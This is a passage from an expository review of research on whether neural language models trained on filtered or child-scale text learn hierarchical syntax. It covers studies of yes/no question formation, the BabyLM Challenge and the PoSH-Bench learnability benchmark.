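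Results were worse on templates B, C and D. Where the two rules agree, models trained on at least 100 million words were nearly perfect on B and C and did well on D. Where only Move-Main gives the right answer, the average model often did worse than the 5-gram baseline, and some groups scored close to zero on C and D, meaning they consistently preferred the question that Move-First would produce. This also happened with models trained on unfiltered text, so removing direct evidence cannot have been the only cause.

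A model can follow different rules on different questions. If it follows Move-First on a share p of the questions and Move-Main on the rest, it will get all the pairs right where the rules agree and a share 1 − p right where they disagree. If p were 0.3, it would score 100% and 70%. Most models had a gap of this kind, which led Warstadt to suggest that they combined several strategies, including Move-First.

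Warstadt also considered an explanation that does not involve Move-First. In the decisive templates, the relative clause separates the fronted auxiliary from its verb, so the model has to connect words that are further apart. A sentence like *Has the man being helped by John seen the cat?* could distinguish the two explanations because it has the same long gap as *Has the man who John is helping seen the cat?* but no second auxiliary that Move-First could pick. The eight templates did not include such sentences, but Warstadt proposed them for a future test.

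Warstadt's positive result comes from the billion-word model with the highest BLiMP score in each condition. Choosing by BLiMP avoided favouring models that happened to be good at the questions. These models nearly always scored above chance on all eight templates, and those trained on written text usually matched or beat the 5-gram baseline. At this scale, the best filtered model did about as well as the best unfiltered one. Warstadt took these results as support for the hypothesis that a learner with no built-in preference for hierarchical rules can reject Move-First through indirect evidence.

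How much support it gives is uncertain. A billion words is far more than any child hears. Models with less training scored at or below the 5-gram baseline, so they may have relied mainly on which words tend to occur together. The best result in a condition also comes from only one model, and in a talk a few months later Warstadt listed the reproducibility of that model's success as an open problem.

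The averages also contain a sign that direct evidence helps. Filtering lowered accuracy on the question templates for models trained on written text, though not on BLiMP. It made little difference for models trained on subtitles and may even have helped slightly. The models trained on written text may have done worse because they lacked the decisive sentences, or because the filter also deleted many harmless questions.

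The two explanations predict different patterns. A shortage of questions in general should lower performance on all eight templates, whereas a shortage of decisive questions should lower it mostly on the templates where only Move-Main gives the right answer. In the dissertation, Warstadt found it unclear whether the drop was larger on those templates, and so thought the loss of ordinary questions was the more likely cause. In the later talk, which presented 24 of the models, Warstadt said clearly that the drop was larger there. If that reading is right, decisive sentences contribute to learning when they are available, even though the best models can manage with very few.

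### How many decisive sentences got through

The most serious objection to the billion-word result is that the filter was imperfect. If 1,000 decisive sentences remained in the text, they might have been enough for the model to learn Move-Main.

Warstadt replied by comparing the filtered models with the unfiltered ones. Unfiltered text has 100 times as many decisive sentences per word, so 10 million words of it should contain 1,000, as many as a billion words of filtered text. If 1,000 were enough, the unfiltered models trained on 10 million words should have rejected Move-First as well as the filtered models trained on a billion, but they did not. On template C, for example, some filtered models clearly rejected Move-First after a billion words, while the 10-million-word models did equally badly with and without filtering. Warstadt concluded that the number of decisive sentences was not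 the main reason for the improvement, though it probably still played some part.

This reply works against the idea that a fixed number of examples teaches the rule regardless of what else the learner knows, but less well against the idea that a model needs both general competence and some direct evidence. To learn anything from *Is the song she is singing from a film?*, a model has to recognise *the song she is singing* as a unit. A model trained on 10 million words may not do that reliably, but one trained on a billion words can, and 1,000 examples might then be enough.

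The estimate of 1,000 is also less secure than the filter's 99% recall suggests. The 99% applies to direct evidence in the broad sense, most of which has a simple subject and does not bear on Move-First. Two of the dissertation's examples have a complex subject. The filter caught one, *Is that Microwave that you gave Dan really expensive?*, but missed the other, a long sentence that begins *would those of you who have not responded to me*. That sentence has no question mark, so the filter could catch it only if the parser identified *would* as coming before its subject.

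One missed sentence in 11,411 is a rate of about 0.009%, nine times the estimate of 0.001%. A single example cannot establish a rate, but it suggests that the filter may be worse at catching the sentences that matter most. At 0.009%, the billion-word models would have seen about 9,000 decisive sentences. The fair comparison would then be with unfiltered models trained on about 100 million words, many of which did much better than those trained on 10 million, so Warstadt's reply would need a new comparison to hold. Decisive sentences would still be two or three times rarer in the filtered text than in speech to Nina and Adam, but the models would have seen many more of them in total than a three-year-old has heard.

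Warstadt proposed adding about as many false examples that support Move-First as there are true examples that the filter misses. The remaining direct evidence would then favour neither rule.

### Filtering other constructions

Filtering can remove any construction that a program can find in text, and later studies have used it beyond yes/no questions. In 2026, researchers filtered child-scale text to study several classic learnability problems at once.

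In 2024, Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues named this general method Filtered Corpus Training, or FiCT. They made a series of training sets, each without one kind of construction that BLiMP tests. One, for example, lacked sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, as in *the newts by the yak swim*. They trained both LSTMs and Transformers on these sets and tested them on the missing constructions. The Transformers were better at predicting text, but the two designs did about equally well on the grammar tests, and both did surprisingly well overall. Transformers are therefore not the only models that can learn from indirect evidence.

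These results cover far more of English grammar than Warstadt's eight templates do, but many BLiMP pairs do not test a hierarchical rule against a linear one. Removing one construction at a time also leaves similar constructions in the training text. A model that never sees a prepositional phrase between subject and verb can still learn from relative clauses that a verb agrees with its subject even when other words separate them.

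In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models can learn a rare English construction from related ones. In phrases such as *a beautiful five days*, the singular *a* introduces a plural noun. They trained Transformers on 100 million words after removing every sentence that contained this construction. The models still assigned it higher probabilities than altered versions such as *a five beautiful days*. Misra and Mahowald then also removed related constructions, such as *a few days*, and concluded from the results that the models had generalized from them. When the training text did include the construction, models learned it better from more varied examples.

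Misra and Mahowald trained their models on no more words than a child might hear by puberty, and they traced the models' success to particular kinds of sentence, which Warstadt's experiment could not do. But the word order in *a beautiful five days* is a local pattern that a learner could pick up without representing nested phrases. The study is good evidence that models learn from indirect evidence, and it leaves open whether they can learn a preference for hierarchical rules this way from the same amount of text.

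Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether decisive sentences in one language help with agreement in English, and got a much less encouraging result. Their unusually strict filter removed every sentence with a noun phrase between a subject and its verb, even when both nouns are singular and the linear and hierarchical rules agree. It also removed sentences with deeply nested clauses. Qin and colleagues had found that sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb push small networks toward the hierarchical rule, so the filter removed much of the likely indirect evidence along with the direct evidence.

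Models trained only on filtered English did little better than guessing on artificial sentences where the linear rule fails, and got 61% of pairs right on a smaller set drawn from real text. The filtered text seems to have been hardly enough to teach these models that verbs agree with their subjects rather than the nearest noun, but the filter is not the only cause of the low scores. During the second stage of training, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze most of the network, so only its representations of individual words could change. They also had no comparison model trained on ordinary English throughout, so it is uncertain how well these small models could have done with all the evidence.

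The small benefit from decisive sentences in the first language depended on shared vocabulary, but surprisingly little was enough. The table gives the gain in accuracy on the artificial sentences, in percentage points, for three amounts of shared vocabulary. A word piece is a word or part of a word that the model treats as one symbol.

| First language | All common word pieces shared | 1,000 shared | None shared |
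|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

With no shared word pieces, the remaining gains were not distinguishable from zero in a statistical analysis of all the runs. With 1,000 shared word pieces, English as a first language helped as much as with the full vocabulary, but only late in training. On sentences from real text, only English as a first language gave a reliable gain.

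A few familiar words in the new text were apparently enough to bring back some of what the models had learned about agreement. The models in the other filtering studies may also depend on familiar words, since the test sentences in those studies used words from the training data.

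## Models trained on the language children hear

Warstadt's filtered models learned from books, Wikipedia and subtitles, and their success was clear only after a billion words. Children learn from conversation, and from far fewer words. For *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues therefore trained networks on transcripts of adults talking to young children and tested them on yes/no questions. The networks learned a good deal of English but mostly failed to form questions the way people do.

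### Six versions of one question

The transcripts came from the North American English part of CHILDES. Yedetore and colleagues removed the children's own utterances, which left 9.6 million words, and used about 8.5 million of them for training. Hart and Risley estimated that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, so the training set is slightly smaller than the low end of that range.

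They trained ten LSTMs and ten four-layer Transformers to predict the next word. On unseen transcripts, the Transformers averaged a perplexity of 19.7 and the LSTMs 20.1, compared with 24.4 for a 5-gram model. Most of the networks also scored above 90% on each type of pair in Zorro, a set of minimal pairs similar to BLiMP but with words common in speech to children. Zorro does not test how yes/no questions relate to statements.

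For that, Yedetore and colleagues generated statements with one auxiliary in the main clause and another in a relative clause inside the subject. The two auxiliaries always required different verb forms. In *The dog who has seen a boy did try*, for example, *has* goes with *seen* and *did* goes with *try*. They made six questions from each statement by varying which auxiliary moved to the front and which one disappeared from its original place:

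| Fronted | Deleted | Question |
|---|---|---|
| main | main | *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?* |
| main | first | *Did the dog who seen a boy did try?* |
| main | neither | *Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?* |
| first | first | *Has the dog who seen a boy did try?* |
| first | main | *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* |
| first | neither | *Has the dog who has seen a boy did try?* |

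They then recorded which of the six questions each network gave the highest probability. The LSTMs and Transformers both most often chose *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* and chose the correct question second least often. Two of the six, the correct question and the same question with an extra *did*, follow a hierarchical rule for the first word. Together they made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the Transformers', while guessing would give 33%.

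Children make different mistakes. The most common error in Crain and Nakayama's experiment was an extra auxiliary, and none of the children's questions followed Move-First. However, Ben Ambridge and colleagues found occasional Move-First errors in 2008.

The networks' preferred question does not follow Move-First either, since that rule would give *Has the dog who seen a boy did try?* The preferred question differs from the correct one only in its first word, and every short stretch of it is ordinary English. To reject it, a network has to detect that *has* at the beginning does not fit *try* at the end. The result may therefore reflect difficulty connecting distant words, which Warstadt had also considered as an explanation for the earlier models, rather than a preference for a rule about word order.

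### Turning statements into questions

A question alone does not show which statement a speaker would derive it from, so in a second experiment Yedetore and colleagues had networks turn statements into questions, as McCoy and colleagues had done with their miniature English. The training data were 10,870 questions from CHILDES, each paired with its statement, such as *Those are your checkers* and *Are those your checkers?* Some networks learned only from these pairs. Others first learned to predict the next word in the full training set, which gave them access to any indirect evidence in the transcripts.

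On unseen questions from the same transcripts, nearly every output began with the right word. The Transformers produced the whole question correctly 87% of the time without the earlier training and 93% with it. The corresponding figures for the LSTMs were 68% and 66%.

The networks did much worse on generated statements with a relative clause inside the subject. They almost never wrote the whole question correctly, even when Move-Main and Move-First gave the same question, so Yedetore and colleagues compared only the first words. Where the rules disagreed, both the LSTMs and the Transformers followed Move-First more often than Move-Main. Training the networks to predict words before training them to form questions made the LSTMs modestly more likely to follow Move-Main and the Transformers less likely.

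The networks' choice also depended on which two auxiliaries the sentence contained. With some pairs they usually fronted the first auxiliary, while with others they fronted the same word wherever it stood, or began with some other word. A learner could thus have a rule such as "prefer *can* to *do*", which is neither hierarchical nor linear. Yedetore and colleagues found only one earlier study of question learning that considered such word-specific rules.

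### How far the failure counts against learning from text

Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning from text alone, in the way people do, requires stronger biases than those of LSTMs and Transformers. Their results rule out the view that any learner that captures the statistical patterns of children's input will also learn Move-Main, but some other learner without a hierarchical bias could still succeed. Yedetore and colleagues think this less likely, because LSTMs and Transformers are the best general-purpose learners at modelling the probabilities of text. If the transcripts contained clear evidence for the hierarchical rule, these networks should have been able to use it.

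That argument assumes a network that predicts words well will also apply the right rule to new sentences. The RoBERTa experiments on ambiguous tasks give a reason to doubt this, because the models learned to represent grammatical features long before they tended to use them.

Mueller and Linzen's results also complicate the conclusion, because one of their T5 models, pretrained on 5 million words of CHILDES, began 73% of test questions with the main auxiliary. Yedetore and colleagues' networks did worse despite having more text. The two studies differed in too many ways to isolate the reason. Mueller and Linzen's models were trained to restore missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next word, and they went through the transcripts dozens of times. They then learned the question task from about nine times as many examples, many of which were statements to copy. The miniature-language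 experiments showed that copying statements can push a network toward the hierarchical rule.

The negative result is therefore strong evidence about the networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained, but weaker evidence about learners without a hierarchical bias in general. It does show that a network can predict words well and score highly on general grammar tests while failing on the construction at the centre of Chomsky's argument.

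### Whether speech to children is better training text

If the language adults use with children were especially easy to learn from, a model might need fewer words of it. The best-known evidence comes from *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021), which trained a small version of RoBERTa on 5 million words of speech to American children aged one to six. The model scored 80.5% on Zorro, a test created for it, while the public RoBERTa, trained on 6,000 times as many words, scored 81.0%.

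Much of this success came from changes to the model. RoBERTa's standard design scored only 59.2% after training on the same 5 million words. In ordinary RoBERTa training, the network must predict some words that are still visible in the passage, which requires only copying. Removing those predictions raised BabyBERTa's accuracy from 56.4% to 80.5%.

Huebner and colleagues then trained the same model on different texts. BabyBERTa averaged 77.2% with speech to children, 73.0% with Wikipedia and 79.0% with news articles rewritten for schoolchildren. The 80.5% was the best of three runs. The advantage of speech to children over Wikipedia came mainly from test items that were questions. At least 40% of the sentences in the CHILDES text are questions, compared with at most 1% in Wikipedia.

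Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of the same size on CHILDES and on an equal amount of Wikipedia text, 2.3 to 4.3 million words depending on the language. The agreement tests in the table check whether a verb matches its subject.

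| Test | GPT-2, speech to children | GPT-2, Wikipedia | RoBERTa, speech to children | RoBERTa, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| English agreement | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| French agreement | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| German agreement | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Only GPT-2 on Zorro benefited clearly from speech to children. Its scores on individual types of Zorro pair show where the benefit came from:

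| Type of pair (GPT-2) | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in a simple question | 80% | 58% |
| Words like *any* in a question | 65% | 8% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 55% | 83% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 61% | 72% |

The last two rows matter most for hierarchy, because other words separate the subject from its verb. The model trained on speech to children scored close to chance on both. Its average over all of Zorro doesn't show this, because higher scores on the questions offset these low ones.

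Padovani and colleagues suspected that word familiarity might also favour one training set over the other, so they built new agreement pairs from words that occurred in both, ranging from rare to common. Half of the pairs used vocabulary chosen from CHILDES and half from Wikipedia. In English, the Wikipedia model scored 72% and 75% on the two halves, and the CHILDES model scored 63% on both. The Wikipedia model also scored higher on both halves in French and German. One possible reason is that speech to children repeats the same words and phrases so often that a model can memorize them instead of finding a more general pattern. Their statistical evidence for this was weak. Models whose choices depended more on word frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only −0.34 and could easily have been due to chance.

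They also retested two BabyBERTa models that Huebner and colleagues had released, and got 66% and 68% on Zorro instead of about 80%. The teams scored sentences differently for models of this type, which may explain the gap. If so, the scoring method affects accuracy more than the choice of training text, which changed BabyBERTa's average by at most 6 points.

### More text and more kinds of text

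Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five texts of about 29 million words each. One was a set of conversations with children that they had GPT-4 write, and another was a sample of the mixed text from the BabyLM Challenge. The table gives Zorro scores.

| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 58.4% |
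| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Wikipedia, including Simple English | 78.2% | 60.8% |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% |

GPT-2 did as well when trained on CHILDES as on Wikipedia, but better when trained on subtitles or the mixture. RoBERTa did much worse than GPT-2 on every text except the artificial conversations. Feng and colleagues used RoBERTa in nearly its standard size, and its 58.4% on CHILDES is close to the 59.2% that Huebner and colleagues got from the standard design trained on a sixth as many words. The artificial conversations may have helped RoBERTa partly because it received each one separately, whereas it received the other texts in long blocks. These conversations don't show what a child could learn, because GPT-4, which generated them, was trained on an enormous amount of text.

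Adults use longer and more complex sentences as children grow, so Feng and colleagues tested whether models learn better from conversations arranged by the child's age. GPT-2 scored 75.6% when trained in that order, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered its score by only about one point. The researchers concluded that children probably need less language than models because they learn more efficiently, not because their input is better.

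The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Speech to children contains many more questions than Wikipedia, which has more varied words and longer sentences. Which text trains the better model depends on what the test contains, and the model's design and the scoring method can change the result by more than the text does. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an advantage for learning verb meanings may come from spoken language in general. Models trained on speech between adults coped with disrupted training text about as well as those trained on speech to children, and both coped better than models trained on writing.

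None of these comparisons tested which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples. They measure how well models learned the grammar in their training text, so they cannot overturn Yedetore and colleagues' result.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers had been using different texts, model sizes and tests, which made their results hard to compare. Warstadt, Leshem Choshen and others therefore announced the BabyLM Challenge in December 2022. The first round, in 2023, drew 162 models from 31 teams (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

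Entrants could train on 10 million words in the Strict-Small track or 100 million in the Strict track. The Loose track allowed 100 million words plus unlimited non-linguistic material, such as images or music. The organizers supplied the text. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly subtitles, and about 40% was intended or suitable for children. Only 4.2 million of the 100 million words came from CHILDES, because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children were available.

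ELC-BERT, introduced by Charpentier and Samuel (2023) in *Not all layers are equally as important*, won both text-only tracks. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes to the next. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, combined using learned weights. Most of the model's success probably came from LTG-BERT, the earlier design it builds on, which combines several improvements to the Transformer. Charpentier and Samuel described the improvement over LTG-BERT on one set of tests as modest and possibly due to chance.

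| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP | Yes/no question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% | 88% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85% | 94% |
| Best baseline (OPT) | 100 million | 75% | 85% |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | about 2 trillion word pieces | 84% | 91% |

ELC-BERT did slightly better on BLiMP than Llama 2, a large model Meta released in 2023, and came within 4 points of the 88.6% that individual people scored. The comparison with people is approximate because the organizers removed test pairs containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word text.

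The comparison with children also favors the model because it trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times, so it processed at least 20 billion words in each track. The organizers called hundreds of passes cognitively implausible.

### High grammar scores and the choice of rule

The yes/no question pairs in the table test Move-Main more directly than BLiMP does. They came from the templates Warstadt had used for the filtered models, and Move-First also gives the right answer in half of those templates.

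If the two halves contributed equal numbers of pairs, a model that always followed Move-First would score 50%. ELC-BERT's overall scores of 94% and 88% would then mean that it got at least 88% and 76% of the decisive pairs right, respectively. These scores are encouraging for child-scale text. But the organizers' vocabulary filter may have left more pairs from one half than the other, and some of Warstadt's decisive pairs can be solved using short word sequences, as the 5-gram model's results showed. The training text also contained some decisive questions because it had not been filtered to remove them.

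The 2023 round also included MSGS, the ambiguous tasks on which RoBERTa preferred linguistic rules only after training on billions of words. The organizers used six pairings of a linguistic feature with a surface feature, which was either the presence of *the* or the order of *the* and *a*. Positive scores again mean a preference for the linguistic feature, and negative scores mean a preference for the surface feature. The table includes BootBERT, the runner-up in the Strict track, which is also based on LTG-BERT.

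| Linguistic feature and surface rival | ELC-BERT, 10 million | ELC-BERT, 100 million | BootBERT, 100 million | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb in *-ing*, presence of *the* | 0.95 | 0.71 | −0.99 | −0.95 | −0.77 |
| Main verb in *-ing*, order of *the* and *a* | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.94 | −0.96 |
| Control construction, presence of *the* | 0.02 | −0.51 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
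| Control construction, order of *the* and *a* | −0.71 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0.23 |
| Adjective, presence of *the* | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.34 | 0.36 | −0.19 |
| Adjective, order of *the* and *a* | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.74 |
| Average | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.24 |

On the ambiguous MSGS tasks, ELC-BERT's average preference for linguistic rules was very weak after training on 100 million words and absent after 10 million. The overall results table in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives it a higher MSGS score, 0.47, apparently because that average includes the control tasks, in which no surface rule competes with the linguistic one.

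The first two rows are the most relevant to hierarchy. ELC-BERT strongly preferred the main-verb feature at both sizes of training text, which would be remarkable for a model trained on 10 million words if the scores were reliable. Two other results make them hard to trust. BootBERT switched from almost always following the surface rule to almost always following the main verb when only the surface rival changed. The public RoBERTa usually followed the main verb in the 2020 study when the rival was *the*, but here it almost always followed the surface rule. The 2020 study and the competition fine-tuned the model differently, so MSGS scores seem to depend heavily on details of fine-tuning. Repeated runs with several settings would show whether ELC-BERT's preference is stable.

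### What later rounds changed

The organizers dropped MSGS after 2023, so later winners' scores provide little evidence of which rule a model tends to adopt. Bazin and colleagues describe the other changes in a retrospective published in September 2026.

In 2024, the challenge let entrants choose their own training text within the word limit. The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. It scored 81% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Only about 19% of its training text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. Much of the rest came from educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style text.

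The 2025 round limited training to ten passes through the text and added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. It also ranked models separately on language-processing tasks and on resemblance to people (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026, *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*). Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner on the language-processing tasks adjusted which words it hid during training according to how well it could already predict them. According to Bazin and colleagues, its training text contained no speech to children. The leading model trained on 100 million words in their comparison scored 77% on BLiMP, 9 points below GPT-BERT's score the year before. The ten-pass limit probably contributed to the drop, though no controlled comparison isolates its effect.

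The 2026 round kept the ten-pass limit and added a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The track uses texts from BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate text in more than 45 languages.

The competition's rules on how often a model may reread its input have become more realistic. But the winning entries have used less of the speech that children hear, because entries are scored on accuracy and the rules do not require a realistic mixture of training text.

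### The 2026 retrospective

Bazin and colleagues asked what this research can reveal about how children learn syntax. They found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human scores, and that most of the improvement comes within the first 10 million words. Models that fill in hidden words, as BERT does, usually beat models that predict the next word. They consider this awkward for the comparison with children, because children learn to produce sentences and BERT-style models are not designed to do so. The models do worst on the constructions linguists cite in arguments for innate grammar, as PoSH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, shows in detail.

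They distinguish two uses of language models. A model can serve as a proof of concept, showing that some learner without built-in grammar can acquire a rule from realistic input. It can also serve as a model of the child, which should learn much as children do under similar conditions. They argue that current results support neither use. Claims that language models have refuted Chomsky's argument therefore go beyond the evidence from child-scale training, but the models' failures do not show that innate grammar is necessary.

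They argue against language models as models of the child partly because replacing Wikipedia with speech to children changes benchmark scores very little. They reason that a learner resembling a child should benefit from a child's input. This inference is shaky, because researchers disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear little such speech and still learn their language. Similar average scores can also hide large differences in opposite directions, as Padovani and colleagues' results for questions and agreement show.

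Their criticism of using models as a proof of concept is stronger. A proof of concept requires only one model that succeeds with the amount and kind of input a child gets, but so far no model has done so consistently on tests designed to distinguish a hierarchical rule from its alternatives.

### Adding meaning and images

Text leaves out meaning, as well as the melody of speech and the visible surroundings. Yedetore and colleagues think meaning may also carry clues to phrase structure. A child who understands *the boy who has talked can read* knows that the sentence is about a boy's ability to read, which links *the boy* to *can read* across the intervening clause.

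In 2024, Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim trained Transformers on sentences paired with representations of their meanings. These networks favoured the hierarchical rule more than networks trained on the sentences alone. The experiment shows that a learner without a built-in hierarchical preference can use meaning as evidence for the hierarchical rule. But the networks received the correct meaning with each sentence, while a child has to work it out from the situation.

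Text paired with images is closer to what a child receives than text alone. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and Timothy Baldwin reported in 2025 that images helped language models generalize hierarchically when it was clear how the words matched the picture, as in artificial scenes, but not with natural images, where the match was harder to find. They suggested that a learner may need further signals, such as where a speaker is looking, to connect words with the right parts of a scene.

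The BabyLM entries that used more than text had similar difficulties. In 2023, training on music brought small gains on a few tests, and a model trained on pictures and text only slightly outperformed the 10-million-word baselines. Another team combined text with recorded speech but did not train its model long enough to get a clear result.

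## Four classic learnability cases tested at child scale

Linguists have applied the poverty of the stimulus argument to many constructions besides the yes/no question. Researchers had mostly tested language models on these one at a time, with different training texts and scoring methods, which made the results hard to compare. In 2026, Yang, Bisazza, Schneider and Wilcox put four of the best-known cases into one benchmark, PoSH-Bench, and trained their own models on 10 to 100 million words. They concluded that models trained on 10 million words without direct evidence can generalize better than chance, though they learn less efficiently than children. Results from their control models cast doubt on the conclusion that the models generalize without direct evidence.

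### One pair from each case

PoSH-Bench has nine types of minimal pair. For each type, Yang and colleagues generated 500 pairs from templates and checked them by hand. The templates produce pairs like these:

| Case | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | *Can the boy who has seen the dog swim?* | *Has the boy who seen the dog can swim?* |
| Islands | *Who should the man call before visiting Anna?* | *Who should the man call Anna before visiting?* |
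| Binding | *The woman said that the boy hurt himself* | *The woman said that the boy hurt herself* |
| *Wanna* | *When does Anna wanna sleep?* | *Who does Anna wanna sleep?* |

In question formation, the ungrammatical sentence is always the one that Move-First produces, so every pair separates the hierarchical rule from the linear one.

An island is a phrase that a question word cannot come from. In the ungrammatical example, *who* would have to be the object of *visiting*, inside the island *before visiting*. Relative clauses and embedded questions such as *whether Anna left* are islands too, and PoSH-Bench tests all three types.

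Binding determines which noun phrase a pronoun can refer to. A reflexive such as *himself* needs a matching noun phrase in its own clause, so in *The man said the boy hurt himself*, it must refer to the boy. The matching phrase must also c-command the reflexive, as in the task that BERT learned. PoSH-Bench tests that requirement with separate pairs.

English speakers can shorten *Who do you want to play with?* to *Who do you wanna play with?* But they cannot use *wanna* in *Who do you want to play with you?*, where *who* is the person playing. On the standard analysis, a silent copy of *who* sits between *want* and *to* and blocks the contraction. Since nobody can hear the copy, many linguists have attributed the restriction to innate grammar.

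A child could in principle hear direct evidence about question formation and binding, but no sentence directly shows that a phrase is an island or that *wanna* is impossible in some contexts. The learner has to infer these restrictions from what people never say.

### Training text with and without direct evidence

Yang and colleagues chose 10, 30 and 50 million words as low, middle and high estimates of what a child hears by age five, and added 100 million to represent early adolescence. In the three smaller datasets, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including conversations with children, conversations between adults, and subtitles. The rest came from simple stories, old books and Simple English Wikipedia. The 100-million-word dataset was only 38% speech, so it differs from the others in composition as well as size.

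To remove direct evidence about question formation, the researchers deleted every question in which their parser found a relative clause on the subject, about 0.22% of all sentences. For binding, they deleted sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a reflexive, a further 0.07%. They then checked 1,000 suspicious sentences for each case. They found six decisive sentences about binding, which suggests that about 30 remained among 1.5 million sentences. They found no decisive questions, but they had checked only 1,000 of about 11,000 candidates, so up to about 30 could have escaped notice.

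For each text of up to 50 million words, Yang and colleagues made a second version that restored the direct evidence but kept the same number of sentences. As a control, they used equal amounts of Wikipedia.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style Transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, with three runs of each neural network. The Transformers had four layers when trained on 10 million words and twelve when trained on more. All the test words were common in both the child-scale text and Wikipedia, so unfamiliar words should not have determined the results.

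### What "above chance" shows

The table gives the average score for each case. The models trained on 10 and 50 million words had no direct evidence about questions or binding. Yang and colleagues did not filter the 100-million-word text, so the models trained on it had direct evidence about both.

| Case | 5-gram, 10 million | LSTM, 10 million | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million |
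|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58% | 75% | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| Question formation | 61% | 53% | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| Binding | 45% | 50% | 53% | 65% | 73% |
| *Wanna* | 77% | 65% | 78% | 85% | 92% |

A model that ignores grammar can score above or below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that tracks word frequency can beat chance if the grammatical sentences contain more common words, but will fall below chance if the ungrammatical ones do. The 5-gram model's score is a better baseline than 50%, as in Warstadt's tests of the filtered models.

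By that standard, the Transformer trained on 10 million words learned nothing measurable about two of the four cases. It scored 5 points below the 5-gram model on question formation and about the same as it on *wanna*.

Its lead on islands is uneven. On phrases such as *before visiting*, it scored 74% and the 5-gram model 72%. On relative clauses, it scored 37% and the 5-gram model 26%, both below chance. Most of its success came from embedded questions, where it scored 94% and the 5-gram model 77%. Many of those pairs differ only in whether a clause begins with *that* or *whether*, as in *What did the man know that Anna bought?* and *What did the man know whether Anna bought?* Since *that* is far more common, a model can often choose correctly without knowing about islands. One 5-gram model, trained on 50 million words that included direct evidence, got all of these pairs right.

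Binding scores improved steadily with more text, but about three quarters of the improvement came from pairs that do not require a hierarchical rule. Two kinds of pair test whether a reflexive is in the same clause as the noun it refers to. In the first, such as *The woman said that the boy hurt himself*, the linear rule "match the nearest noun" gives the right answer. In the second, the two sentences differ only in the form of a verb, as in *The woman saw herself hugging the boy* and *The woman saw herself hugged the boy*. Across both kinds, the Transformer's score rose from 61% at 10 million words to 91% at 100 million.

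The c-command pairs are harder. In *The girl said that the man who saw the woman hurt himself*, the nearest noun is *woman*, so the linear rule wrongly gives *herself*. In other c-command pairs, such as *The man said that John's sister admired herself*, the linear rule gives the correct reflexive. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that follows the linear rule will score 50%. The Transformers scored close to that, with 45% at 10 million words and 55% at 100 million.

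Neither more text nor direct evidence improved question formation. The Transformers scored between 53% and 56% at 10, 30 and 50 million words, whether or not the text contained decisive questions. Because the models failed even with both direct and indirect evidence, the test cannot show whether indirect evidence alone would be enough.

The pairs may be hard for the reason Warstadt and Yedetore's team suggested for their own models. The incorrect question, *Has the boy who seen the dog can swim?*, contains the odd sequence *who seen*, but the correct one, *Can the boy who has seen the dog swim?*, contains the odd sequence *dog swim*. To choose reliably, a model has to connect *can* at the beginning with *swim* at the end. The public GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, averaged 79%.

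GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, scored above 90% on all nine types and between 97% and 100% on question formation. Yang and colleagues asked it which of two sentences was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities. Its success is good evidence that the pairs are well formed and that a language model can solve them, but not that a model can do so after reading only as many words as a child hears.

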